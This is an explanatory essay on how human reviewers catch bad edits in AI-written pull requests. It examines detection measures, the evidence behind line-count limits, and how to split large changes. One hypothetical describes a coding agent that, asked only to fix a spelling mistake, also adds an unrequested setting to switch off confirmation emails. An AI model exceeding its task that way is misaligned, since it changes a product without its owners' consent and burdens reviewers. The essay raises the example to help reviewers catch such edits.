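# Reviewing AI-generated code changes: how the size of a change and static typing affect what human reviewers catch

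## What a reviewer has to catch, and how catching is measured

In code review, another programmer reads a proposed change to a program before the change joins the team's shared code. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which used trained moderators, checklists and face-to-face meetings. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how open-source projects, and later companies, replaced the meetings with a lighter process in which a colleague reads small changes on a screen when it suits them and types comments beside the lines.

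Until recently, the author of a change was a person too. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no step-by-step human direction. In some companies, AI tools now write most of the changes reviewers see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which the share of changes the company attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Many teams still rely on a human reviewer to stop bad changes.

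### From an agent's edit to a merge

An agent works on a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits affect nobody else. It may run the project's tests there before handing anything over, as GitHub describes for its own agent, Copilot. Then it opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. The pull request contains a description, a discussion, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. Reviewers mostly read the diff, and it does not mark lines that the agent should have changed but didn't.

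Two sorts of automated check usually run before or alongside the human reading. Automated tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they cover the cases that somebody thought of. The type check works differently. Static typing is a language feature that makes it possible to check what kinds of values a program handles (numbers, text, lists) before the program runs, and the type checker, often part of a compiler, is the program that does the checking. Three lines of Python are enough to show it:

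```python
def shout(name: str) -> str:
    return name.upper()
shout(42)
```

The first line declares that `shout` takes text and returns text. A type checker reads the code without running it and rejects the last line because 42 is a number. Python is a dynamic language and doesn't enforce the declaration at run time, so the program fails only when it reaches the bad call, because numbers have no `upper` operation. If that call is in code that runs once a year, the error may not appear for up to a year. The type checker can't determine whether `shout` should return capital letters.

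The last step before merging is approval. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, one from the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve. That reviewer no longer has to be human, because *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer toward the required number. Once the approvals and checks are complete, somebody merges the branch into the shared code.

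### Four kinds of bad edit

A bad edit is any part of a change that a fully informed reviewer would have rejected. We can divide bad edits into four kinds by what a reviewer needs to know to notice them.

A mechanical inconsistency is a mismatch between two parts of the code. For example, the agent changes `send(email)` to `send(email, language)` but updates only eleven of the twelve places that call it, so the twelfth still passes one value. Because the agent didn't change that call, someone reading only the diff would have to search for it, while a type checker normally reports it immediately.

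A local logic error is wrong within a few lines, and everything the reviewer needs is on the screen. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, used one in an experiment. The comment above the code promises a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, and the code reads:

```java
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5)
```

Customers at level 2 get nothing. Every value has the right type, so the type checker accepts the line.

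An unintended change of behaviour is the characteristic failure of a refactor, a change meant to alter the structure of code and leave its behaviour the same. Suppose an agent tidies these two lines of Python

```python
if discount is None:
    discount = 10
```

into `discount = discount or 10`. The new version is shorter and looks equivalent. But Python treats zero as false in an "or", so a customer whose discount was deliberately set at 0 now gets 10. To see it, the reviewer has to ask what the old code did with a value that appears nowhere in the diff. Bug fixes can have side effects of the same sort. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, describe a repair to a missing scrollbar on the settings page of the Firefox browser, after which the search box shifted whenever a search returned no results. Someone checking a scrollbar has little reason to try an empty search.

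Reviewers also have to catch edits that work but should not have been made. For example, an agent asked to fix a spelling mistake in an error message might also add a setting that lets users switch off confirmation emails. The setting works and the tests pass, but nobody wanted it. Only a reviewer who knows what the task was and what the team wants from the product can refuse the edit. Pull requests often lack this information. Kamalı and colleagues cite a count of 333,001 pull requests on GitHub in which 34% of the descriptions were empty.

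### What each measure can show

Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team and gives more people a share in owning it, so a review that finds no bug may still be worth the time.

The detection rate is the number of bad edits the reviewer finds divided by the number in the change. A reviewer who finds 6 bugs has a detection rate of 60% if the change contained 10 and 20% if it contained 30. The review looks the same in both cases, so the rate can't be calculated from the review alone.

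Comparing two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many bugs a change contains, using a method borrowed from counting wild animals. Suppose the first reviewer finds 6 bugs and the second, working alone, finds 5, including 3 that the first also found. If we treat the second reviewer's 5 bugs as a rough sample of the total, the first reviewer caught 3 out of 5, or 60%, so the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. This works if all bugs are about equally easy to find. If the change contained another 20 bugs that neither reviewer was in a position to see, the estimate would still be 10.

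So researchers plant the bugs themselves. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change of five short Java files and put the discount error in one and a missing `break` statement, which doubled the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom, in another. They asked 106 people, most of them professional developers, to review the change as they normally would, without telling them about the bugs. A bug counted as found if the participant left a remark near it that clearly described it. Fifty-two people found the discount error, 50 found the missing `break`, and 30 found neither. That is 102 catches out of a possible 212, or 48%, for two common mistakes in files of about fifty lines each.

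Even this number needs careful interpretation. The participants did not know the code, which probably made the review harder, but the change was short and self-contained, which probably made it easier. The researchers also excluded anyone who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. This was a sensible way to remove people who were not trying, but their approvals would have counted in a workplace, so the 48% describes only reviewers who made an effort. Usable reviews are also hard to collect. This experiment yielded 106 from the 372 people who opened it, and others have been far smaller. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professionals and lists earlier ones with 8 and 11 participants.

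Most evidence about review therefore comes from records of ordinary work. The oldest measure based on these records is defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed. Finding six bugs in a 300-line change, for example, gives a density of 20. A low density can mean that the code was clean or that the reviewer was careless, and this ambiguity matters a good deal when comparing large changes with small ones.

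Review comments are easy to count but sparse. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected from popular Java projects, only 26,685 had even one review comment from a human. Most comments are not about bugs. Kamalı and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and a study of two open-source projects in which 75% of the changes that reviewers prompted were about maintainability (naming, readability, documentation). The absence of a comment is even harder to interpret, because a silent approval (an approving review with no written comment) may follow a careful reading of a good change or no reading at all.

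Fregnan and colleagues are unusual in having data on both comments and detection. In the GitHub data, files that come later in a pull request get fewer comments. In the experiment, people also found the discount error less often when its file came last (18 of 50) than when it came first (34 of 56). For the missing `break`, the figures were 24 of 56 when its file came last and 26 of 50 when it came first, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fewer comments were therefore a fair hint of fewer catches for the discount error, but an unreliable one for the missing `break`.

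Review time has a similar weakness, since it includes time when the reviewer is doing something else. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The researchers take the extra comments as a sign of engagement and the delay as a sign of overloaded reviewers. Both readings are plausible, but comment counts and review times don't measure how many bugs reviewers found.

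Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and later bug fixes are closer measures of what reviewers miss, because they concern escaped defects, the bad edits that passed review and were merged. At the same company, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues call these measures short-horizon proxies that miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and they warn that the changes labeled as AI-written may be the safer ones, so they do not conclude that the missing human reviews had been catching nothing. A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem, trace it to one change, and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it.

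Sometimes even the direction of an effect depends on how the traces are interpreted. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, although GitHub applies the second, stricter one in its approval rule for Copilot.

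### How often ordinary review misses bugs

The best-known figure for bugs that escape review comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues. The paper studied changes that entered the main repository of Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, during 2013. Of the 28,127 reviews that approved these changes, 15,188 (54%) let a bug through. The rate was between 54% and 56% in each of the three largest modules.

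To find the changes that introduced bugs, they used a procedure called SZZ, after its inventors' initials. It starts from a change that fixes a bug and finds the most recent earlier change to each line that the fix removed or altered. It discards any of these earlier changes made after the bug was reported, since they cannot have caused the bug, and marks the rest as having caused it. A review that approved a marked change counts as having missed a bug.

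The procedure ignores lines that a fix adds, so it would never trace the missing `break` from the experiment to anyone, because the repair is one new line. It also flags changes that did not introduce a bug. Kononenko and colleagues checked 429 candidates by hand and threw out 9%, all edits to comments, blank lines or formatting. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) reports 65% accuracy for its version of SZZ, based on what looks like a stricter check of 922 changes from other projects.

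A larger problem is what counted as a fix. Mozilla's tracker, Bugzilla, gives feature requests and documentation work the same kind of number as bugs. Kononenko and colleagues couldn't tell them apart, so they treated every numbered change as a bug fix. A good line that was rewritten for a later feature could therefore count against the reviewer who approved it. They also dropped the largest 5% of changes, those above 650 lines, so the figure doesn't cover very large changes.

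Su and colleagues give a newer Firefox figure that uses a different definition. Of 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025, they found that Bugzilla explicitly links 11,910, or 12.2%, to a new bug. They call this count conservative, since some bugs are never found and others are never linked to their cause. Mozilla's reviewers may have improved between 2013 and 2025, but most of the gap between 54% and 12% probably comes from the different counting methods. The true share of approved changes that contained a bug plausibly lies between the two.

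Both studies count changes that went wrong after approval but not the bugs that reviewers caught beforehand, so even an exact figure would not be a detection rate. In the Mozilla data, catching nine of a change's ten bugs would count as one failed review, the same as approving the change without opening it.

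## How detection changes with the size of a change

Many teams have a rule that a reviewer should see no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The rule comes from a 2006 study of code review at Cisco Systems by Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software. The results appeared in a free book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, by Jason Cohen, Steven Teleki and Eric Brown. The book also credits Fagan with an earlier procedure for inspecting up to 250 lines at IBM.

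### The study at Cisco

For ten months, 50 developers in Bangalore, Budapest and San José reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product, before it entered the shared code. According to Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, every review went through Smart Bear's own tool, and developers could not hold review meetings in person. The tool logged the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects reported. Smart Bear's summary on CMCrossroads reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

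The defect log turned out to be unreliable. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that Smart Bear instead counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. A defect was any code change that would not have happened without the review, so renaming a variable counted as much as fixing a crash. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61% of the reviews, and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines in the rest.

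Smart Bear then compared defect density with review size. Reviews under 200 lines often had several times the average density, while no review over 250 lines had more than 37 defects per thousand lines, according to the passage Brodzinski quotes in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*. Smart Bear concluded from this that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

The company set a speed limit in the same way. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, 87% of reviews found fewer defects per line than average. According to the CMCrossroads summary, a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The summary's third limit, one hour per review, comes from combining the first two, though the summary adds that other research on concentration supports it.

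The data behind the size limit include very few large reviews. In *A bogus study on code review*, the blogger wesleyac (2017) recovered the individual points from the book's chart and counted 213, only two of them above 400 lines. Two reviews are too few to show what happens at 400 lines, let alone at 2,000. The shortage of large reviews is odd, because 3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review. Either the total includes more than the changed lines, or Smart Bear removed most of the large reviews when it pared down its data.

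Dividing by the number of lines also distorts the results for small reviews. One defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 defects per 1,000 lines, well above the study's average, and a change that size can't have a density between 0 and 50. A 250-line change needs ten defects to exceed 37. So the chart would have some very high points on the left and a flatter spread on the right even if reviewers were equally good at finding defects in changes of every size.

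Short changes often contain no bug to find, so the chart should also have many zeros on the left, and it does. Of the 147 reviews that found nothing, 138 covered 100 lines or fewer. wesleyac goes too far in treating this as evidence against the rule. The post is more convincing when it argues that the data don't prove Smart Bear's advice, which wesleyac thinks is mostly right.

### Fewer bugs found, or fewer bugs there

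The deeper problem is the measure itself. Defect density is the product of two things:

found per line = bugs per line × detection rate

If density falls as changes grow, reviewers may be missing more, or large changes may contain fewer bugs per line. Smart Bear used density to measure how effective reviewers were, which works only if changes of every size have the same number of bugs per line. That is probably not true, because large changes often include generated files, test data, moved code, and the same small edit repeated many times. According to the CMCrossroads summary, readers should expect at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, so a different mix of code could halve the density even if reviewers were just as effective.

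What a team cares about is the number of bugs that get through:

escaped defects = lines × bugs per line × (1 − detection rate)

Large changes matter more when coding agents write the code. In a post, Brodzinski compared two similar projects at the software company Lunar Logic, one from before the team adopted Claude and one in which Claude wrote all the code. The median pull request grew from 66 to 210 lines and the mean from 232 to 817. In the second project, one pull request in ten was longer than about 1,800 lines. Brodzinski claims in the subtitle that the team now catches fewer bugs, but infers this from the Cisco study and did not count bugs.

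Consider one reviewer who gets a 200-line change and then a 2,000-line change. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Change | Bugs per 1,000 lines | Bugs present | Detection rate | Bugs found | Found per 1,000 lines | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 10 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2,000 lines, same care | 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2,000 lines, tired reviewer | 10 | 20 | 20% | 4 | 2 | 16 |
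| 2,000 lines, cleaner code | 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Even without fatigue, reviewers who take the same care with the same kind of code miss ten times as many bugs in ten times as many lines, whether those lines come in one 2,000-line change or ten separate 200-line changes. Fatigue adds another six missed bugs. But a researcher who has only the review records sees 4 bugs found in 2,000 lines, and can't tell whether a tired reviewer missed 16 or a careful one missed 4.

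Another part of Smart Bear's study raises the same question of whether a low defect density means that the code had few bugs or that reviewers missed them. In about 15% of the reviews, developers had added explanatory notes to their changes beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. This time Smart Bear took the low density as a good sign, presuming that the developers had caught their own bugs while writing the notes. It checked by reading 300 of the annotated reviews, and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising questions about other parts of the code. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, though that count would not have shown how many bugs remained either.

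The reasoning behind the speed limit may have cause and effect backwards. A reviewer who finds a bug stops to work it out and write it up, which slows the review. Slow reviews would then have a higher density of bugs found even if reading slowly didn't help.

The study's results on size and speed are also hard to reconcile. Smart Bear explained the drop in density by saying that reviewers with a lot to read do a worse job on each file. If so, reviewers should read larger changes faster, but Conley reports that the chapter found no visible relation between size and reading speed. The chapter also described the number of defects found per hour as constant regardless of size. Density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither depends on size, density shouldn't either. The "constant" rate was probably only a loose upper limit. The chapter's evidence for it is that 94% of reviews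 stayed under 20 defects an hour, which would include the many reviews that found none.

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, a later version of the advice, claims that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The Cisco study can't support any such percentage, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, where the number was known, reviewers found 48% of the defects.

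The rule has since spread into teaching and research. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* teaches it as "The 400-Line Rule" and cites a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues of 212,687 pull requests, in which those of 200 to 400 lines accounted for 66% to 75% of the defects detected. These percentages are shares of the defects found, so reviewers who were equally good at every size would produce the same result if pull requests of 200 to 400 lines contained about two thirds of all defects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) counts any pull request with more than 500 changed lines as a "large changeset", one of six warning signs of poor review. This cut-off is a definition adapted from earlier work, so the study of 1.02 million pull requests doesn't test whether reviewers miss more above it.

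### Experiments with planted bugs

Experiments with planted bugs remove the ambiguity. The most relevant one, by Fregnan and colleagues, varied the position of a bug but kept the size of the change fixed. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that reviewers in that experiment were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than one in the last.

The effect in that summary appeared for only one of the two planted bugs, the discount error. The 64% also seems to be a change in the odds (the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't) rather than in the detection rate. When the file came first, 34 people found the bug and 22 didn't. When it came last, 18 found it and 32 didn't. That makes the odds 64% lower, while the detection rate fell from 61% to 36%. By a simple test, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred.

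The missing `break` showed no such effect, which may be luck or may reflect the kind of bug. An experienced programmer can spot a missing `break` while skimming because it is a familiar mistake, but noticing the discount error requires comparing the comment with the condition below it. If the kind of bug explains the difference, tired or hurried reviewers still catch familiar mistakes but miss errors that require this sort of comparison.

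The change in this experiment was about 250 lines, well within SmartBear's recommended range. Rahman and colleagues also found that participants spent significantly less time on the later files. Attention therefore fell even in a change of the recommended size, and for one bug, detection fell with it. This looks more like a gradual decline than a limit at around 400 lines. Still, the result for a bug in the fifth of five files can't be extrapolated to a bug in a 2,000-line change.

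Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli have studied one possible cause, the limited capacity of working memory, which holds only the few items a person is currently thinking about. Rahman and colleagues draw partly on this work to argue that large changes often exceed that capacity, especially when a bug is spread over several places. For example, one file might start storing prices in cents while another, thirty files later, still treats them as euros. Each file makes sense alone, so the reviewer has to remember the first while reading the second to catch the error.

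If this is right, size should matter more for bugs that span files than for local ones. Five files form 10 pairs and fifty files form 1,225, so a change with ten times as many files has over a hundred times as many pairs that might be inconsistent. Most pairs are of unrelated files, so the real growth is slower, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

### File counts and later bug fixes in 182 projects

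In the largest of these studies, Rahman and colleagues collected merged pull requests from ordinary work on 182 popular open-source projects and kept the 330,343 that had a reviewer and changed at least two files. For each file in a pull request, they looked at the next pull request that changed the same file. If a commit in that later pull request changed the file and had a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash" in its message, they labelled the file as having had a bug that got through the earlier review.

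They checked the keywords by hand on 384 commits, and two experienced developers agreed with the labels 97% and 99% of the time. This shows that the later commit was a bug fix, but not that the bug was in the earlier change. The method matches whole files, while the SZZ procedure used on the Mozilla data matches lines. A fix to the first function in a file therefore counts against a reviewer who approved a change to the last one, even if the bug predates that change.

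By this measure, 435,087 of 756,814 files (57.5%) carried a bug. The figure is so high partly because it covers only files that a later pull request changed again. Going by the number of pull requests in each size band, the 330,343 pull requests, 99,425 of which changed ten files or more, must have changed at least 1.7 million files in total. The calculation therefore leaves out more than half of the files, and those labelled as buggy make up at most 26% of all the files under review.

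#### Position in the list

The share of files labelled buggy rises from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The experiment would lead us to expect a rise, but the effect is tiny. Buggy files were on average about a third of a place later than the others (8.95 versus 8.58).

Even this small difference may have nothing to do with attention. Only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison partly sets very large changes against changes of all sizes. Review tools also list files alphabetically by default. In many Java projects this puts the program (`src/main`) before its tests (`src/test`), so early and late files contain different kinds of code. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that alphabetical order may sort files by how bug-prone they are, and that they didn't control for how complex each file was or how often people changed it. In their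 earlier survey of 1,355 developers, more than half reported that they don't follow the alphabetical order.

#### Number of files

Over 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files were labelled buggy, compared with 35.1% in pull requests of ten files and over 59% in those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give the reviewer too little context and very large ones give too much to take in. They explicitly decline to recommend ten files as a target.

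The high rate for small pull requests may be due to the code being changed rather than the review. Many changes to two or three files are probably bug fixes themselves, in troublesome parts of the code where the next change is likely to be another fix.

The dip at ten files deserves suspicion too, starting with how many files it rests on. The published chi-squared statistic, which adds up how far each size group departs from the overall rate, puts a ceiling on that number. A group of n files with rate p contributes

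n × (p − P)² / (P × (1 − P))

where P is the overall rate, here 0.575. For p = 0.351, this comes to about 0.205 per file. The statistic for all twenty size groups together is 6,822, so the ten-file group can't contain more than about 33,000 files, or 4% of the data, even if it accounts for the entire departure.

That could still be a lot of files, but files in the same pull request tend to have the same outcome, so a few projects, or one script that opened hundreds of similar pull requests, could produce the dip. There is no obvious reason why reviewers would do so much better with ten files than with three. Without a breakdown by project to show whether the dip is widespread, it is a poor basis for deciding how large to make a change. Leaving the dip aside, the correlation between size and the buggy label is 0.017, which is close to zero.

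#### Comments

Size has a much clearer effect on comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that a given file gets any comment by about 8.7%. These reductions compound, so going from two files to twenty cuts the odds to about a fifth (0.913^18 ≈ 0.19). Files that do get comments get 1.7% fewer for each additional file. Reviewers of large changes evidently spread a limited number of comments over more files.

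In pull requests of the same size, files later labelled as buggy had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment. Rahman and colleagues call this an attention-effectiveness gap, but add that it doesn't make comments useless. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult files, which also need more fixes. We can't tell whether the comments helped without knowing how many bugs would have remained in the same files if nobody had commented. The drop in comments per file is therefore good evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file in large changes, but only indirect evidence that they miss more bugs.

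### Why lines are a poor unit

Suppose an agent renames `userId` to `customerId` on 1,000 lines. The reviewer has one real decision to make, which is whether the new name is right, and then has to make sure that nothing else has slipped in among the repetitions. Now suppose another agent changes 40 lines of concurrency code, in which several parts of a program run at the same time. Two of the lines are:

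```python
if account.balance >= amount:
    account.balance -= amount
```

This code is correct when one customer makes one withdrawal. But if the balance is 100 and two withdrawals of 80 arrive together, both can pass the check before either subtracts anything, and the account ends at −60. To find the bug, the reviewer has to imagine the steps of both withdrawals happening in different orders. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A rule based on line count would send back the rename and allow the withdrawal code.

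The two examples differ in how many decisions the reviewer has to make and in how much each decision depends on code elsewhere. A two-line edit may require reading several hundred unchanged lines, none of which count toward its size. The number of independent decisions would be a better measure, but decisions are hard to count automatically, which is probably why studies and tools keep using lines and files.

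The sources measure the size of a change differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Brodzinski and Zhong et al. both add the lines inserted to the lines removed, so rewriting 200 lines counts as 400. A team that counts this way could reach Smart Bear's maximum with a change that another team would consider half as large. Rahman et al. count files, and a ten-file change might contain ten changed lines or 10,000.

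### Whether there is a threshold

A threshold would be a size at which the detection rate drops sharply. Experimenters could test for one by planting the same bugs in changes of 100, 400 and 2,000 lines, assigning the changes to reviewers at random, and counting the bugs they find. They would also have to decide what the extra lines should contain, since padding a change with repeated edits tests something different from padding it with new logic. None of the studies above did this, so the limits of 200, 400 and 500 lines are conventions. There may be no single threshold, because a limit that suits a rename would be far too high for concurrency code.

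There is a case for some limit on the size of a change even without evidence that detection drops sharply at a particular size. At the 400 lines an hour that Smart Bear recommends, a 2,000-line change takes five hours to read. A reviewer who spends one hour on it has to read twice as fast as the speed at which Smart Bear assumed people had stopped looking at the code. The speed figures are as uncertain as the size figures, but an hour would be enough only if they were wrong by a large factor. A team that allows changes of this size has to give reviewers the other four hours, use automated tools to check part of the code, or accept that nobody will read some of it closely.

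## One large change or many small ones

A coding agent can deliver 2,000 lines of work as one pull request or as forty, and dividing the work takes little extra effort. The reviewer has the same lines to read either way, but dividing them changes how often the reviewer has to start on something new and which lines appear on the screen together.

### The cost of starting again

Before judging a change, a reviewer has to work out what it is for and how the code around it behaves. This is called loading context, and it takes time even when the change is three lines long. A simple model of the total is:

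review time = (number of changes × time to load context) + (lines × time to read a line)

The second term stays the same however the team divides the work, so one large change always takes the least time. The case for dividing it depends on whether reviewers catch more bugs. Smaller parts should help them catch local bugs, because attention fades over a long diff, as the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues suggested. But other bugs come from a mismatch between two places in the code, like the mix-up of cents and euros. If the two places are in different pull requests, a reviewer may never see them side by side.

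The table below uses an example of 2,000 lines of code with 20 bugs, of which 12 are local and 8 involve two places in the code. The reading speed is the 400 lines an hour that Smart Bear recommends. All the other numbers are invented, including the ten minutes a reviewer takes to understand the context.

| | 1 change | 8 changes | 80 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in each | 2,000 | 250 | 25 |
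| Loading context | 10 min | 1 h 20 min | 13 h 20 min |
| Reading | 5 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| Total time | 5 h 10 min | 6 h 20 min | 18 h 20 min |
| Local bugs found (of 12) | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Bugs between places found (of 8) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Bugs missed | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Reviewers catch two more bugs when one large change is split into eight, and the review takes 70 minutes longer. Going from eight changes to eighty adds another twelve hours, and reviewers catch one bug fewer than with eight. The gain on local bugs levels off because reviewers can already read 250 lines with some care, while each further split separates more code that belongs together.

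With these numbers, loading context for a change takes as long as reading 67 lines, so anyone reviewing smaller changes spends more time loading context than reading. For 2,000 lines, the two times are equal at 30 changes. A reviewer who has only six hours for the eighty changes will have to skip most of the loading, and will then probably miss some of the local bugs too.

Where a change is split matters as much as how many pieces it is split into. If eight smaller changes keep related code together, the reviewer might find four of the eight bugs that span more than one place in the code, which would leave ten bugs undetected in all. If the splits separate the code involved in each of those eight bugs, 14 bugs would go undetected, as many as with the undivided change, and the review would still take the extra 70 minutes.

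The model's fixed loading time is a crude simplification. One person who reviews eight related changes in a sitting does most of the loading once, while eight people who review one each must all do it in full.

### An experiment with one pull request or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review the same code either as one pull request or as two. The program was a Java arcade game of about 3,000 lines, and the participants first added three features to it to become familiar with the code.

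The change covered about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and included a refactor that moved a method from the separate enemy classes into their parent class. The researchers planted three bugs. Fourteen reviewers got everything in one pull request, and the other fourteen got the new behaviour and the refactor in separate pull requests.

Reviewers didn't find more bugs when the change was split into two pull requests. Those with one pull request made 20 of 42 possible catches (48%), and those with two made 17 (40%), a difference that chance could easily produce. But the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spread gives a 95% range for the effect of splitting, from a gain of about 12 percentage points to a loss of about 26.

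The groups did differ in false alarms. Six people with the single pull request reported a bug that wasn't there, compared with one person in the group with two pull requests. One of them objected to an unused variable that in fact set how many times a loop ran. Di Biase and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives about 0.08, so the result is only suggestive. In screen recordings, people with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code was used, which could plausibly explain the difference.

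The paper also concludes that dividing the change led reviewers to suggest more improvements. They made 19 suggestions when the change was divided and 7 when it wasn't, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.4), and the number of suggestions varied so much between reviewers that a few talkative ones could account for the difference.

The second pull request didn't add to the total time either. The median review took 12 minutes 39 seconds with two pull requests and 13 minutes 51 seconds with one. This doesn't refute the cost model, because everyone had just been working in the same small program and already had most of it in mind. Switching between pull requests may have slowed people down, since the median time from the first bug found to the second was 375 seconds with two pull requests and 222 with one, but only six people in each group found a second bug.

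A hundred lines is also short enough to read comfortably in one piece, whereas the argument for dividing concerns changes many times longer. The other studies that di Biase and colleagues summarise are more favourable to dividing. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that people review significantly better when changes are small. Tao and Kim split up changes that mixed several purposes and gave the parts to students, who did better on review tasks in about the same time. Together these results make it plausible that dividing a large change helps, but they don't show how much it helps or how finely to divide.

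### Where to make the cuts

The Java experiment divided changes by purpose, which lets a reviewer ask one question at a time. In a refactor, any change in behaviour is a mistake, but a new feature is meant to change behaviour, so the reviewer has to decide whether the new behaviour is right. Suppose an agent moves a 60-line function to another file and also changes one `>` to `>=`. A combined diff may show 60 lines removed from one file and 60 added to the other, with the changed character somewhere among them. If the agent moves the function first and changes the comparison separately, the second diff is a single line.

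Dividing a large change into small ones can fail when the first part makes no sense without the second. An agent might split a function in two because a later feature needs only one of the halves. A reviewer who sees only the split cannot tell whether it is a good idea, and must either approve it on trust or read the feature as well, which defeats the purpose of separating them.

Agents seem to mix purposes in one pull request more often than people do. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted merged pull requests by hand and found more than one purpose in 85 of the 213 written with Claude Code (39.9%), compared with 27 of the 221 written by people (12.2%). But the most common combinations were a feature, fix or refactor with its tests. Most reviewers would want to see those together, so the 39.9% overstates how many of these pull requests needed to be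 split.

A team can also divide a change by directory, so that each part goes to the people who own that code. They have less to learn before reviewing it, and they know which edits are dangerous there. However, they can miss errors where the parts meet. In the cents and euros example, the billing team sees that its files now use cents throughout, and the shop team sees that its own files use euros throughout. Both teams reasonably approve, but nobody has looked at the line where a price passes from one part to the other. Someone has to review that connection separately. The parts may also have to be merged at the same time, since the program is broken if only one of them is merged.

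The easiest way to divide a large change is into commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request. The pull request still has one description, one discussion and one approval, and a reviewer can read the commits in order or open the combined diff. Dividing the change this way helps only if the commits are worth reading. An agent that commits as it works may add code in the second commit and delete it in the ninth, so a reviewer reading in order studies code that no longer exists. The agent can rearrange its work into a clean sequence before submitting it, but this hides the false starts, which some developers would rather keep. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who wants to see the prompts and failed attempts behind AI-written code.

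### Stacks, and approvals that go out of date

The parts often depend on one another. For example, the third change may add a function that the seventh calls. Developers can submit such work as a stack, a series of changes in which each builds on the one before. The author can keep working before the first change is approved, and reviewers can read several parts at once, but the changes have to merge in order, starting with the first.

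Suppose the third change in a stack adds a function called `find_user`, which returns `None` when there is no such user. The seventh change contains these lines:

```python
if find_user(email) is None:
    create_user(email)
```

Suppose a reviewer checks the seventh change against the third and approves it. The person reviewing the third change then reasonably asks for `find_user` to raise an error when it finds nobody, and the agent complies. The code in the seventh change is the same, but with a new email address the program now stops at `find_user` and never creates the user. The approval no longer holds, so the team needs a rule for reopening later reviews when an earlier change alters something they rely on.

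Stacks change often enough during review for this to matter. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,580 stacks in 15 open-source projects that use the review tool Gerrit. By the end of the review, 33.5% of the changes in those stacks no longer had the same change directly beneath them. Most stacks were very short, with a median of two changes in 12 of the 15 projects, so the study provides little evidence about anything like a forty-part stack from an agent.

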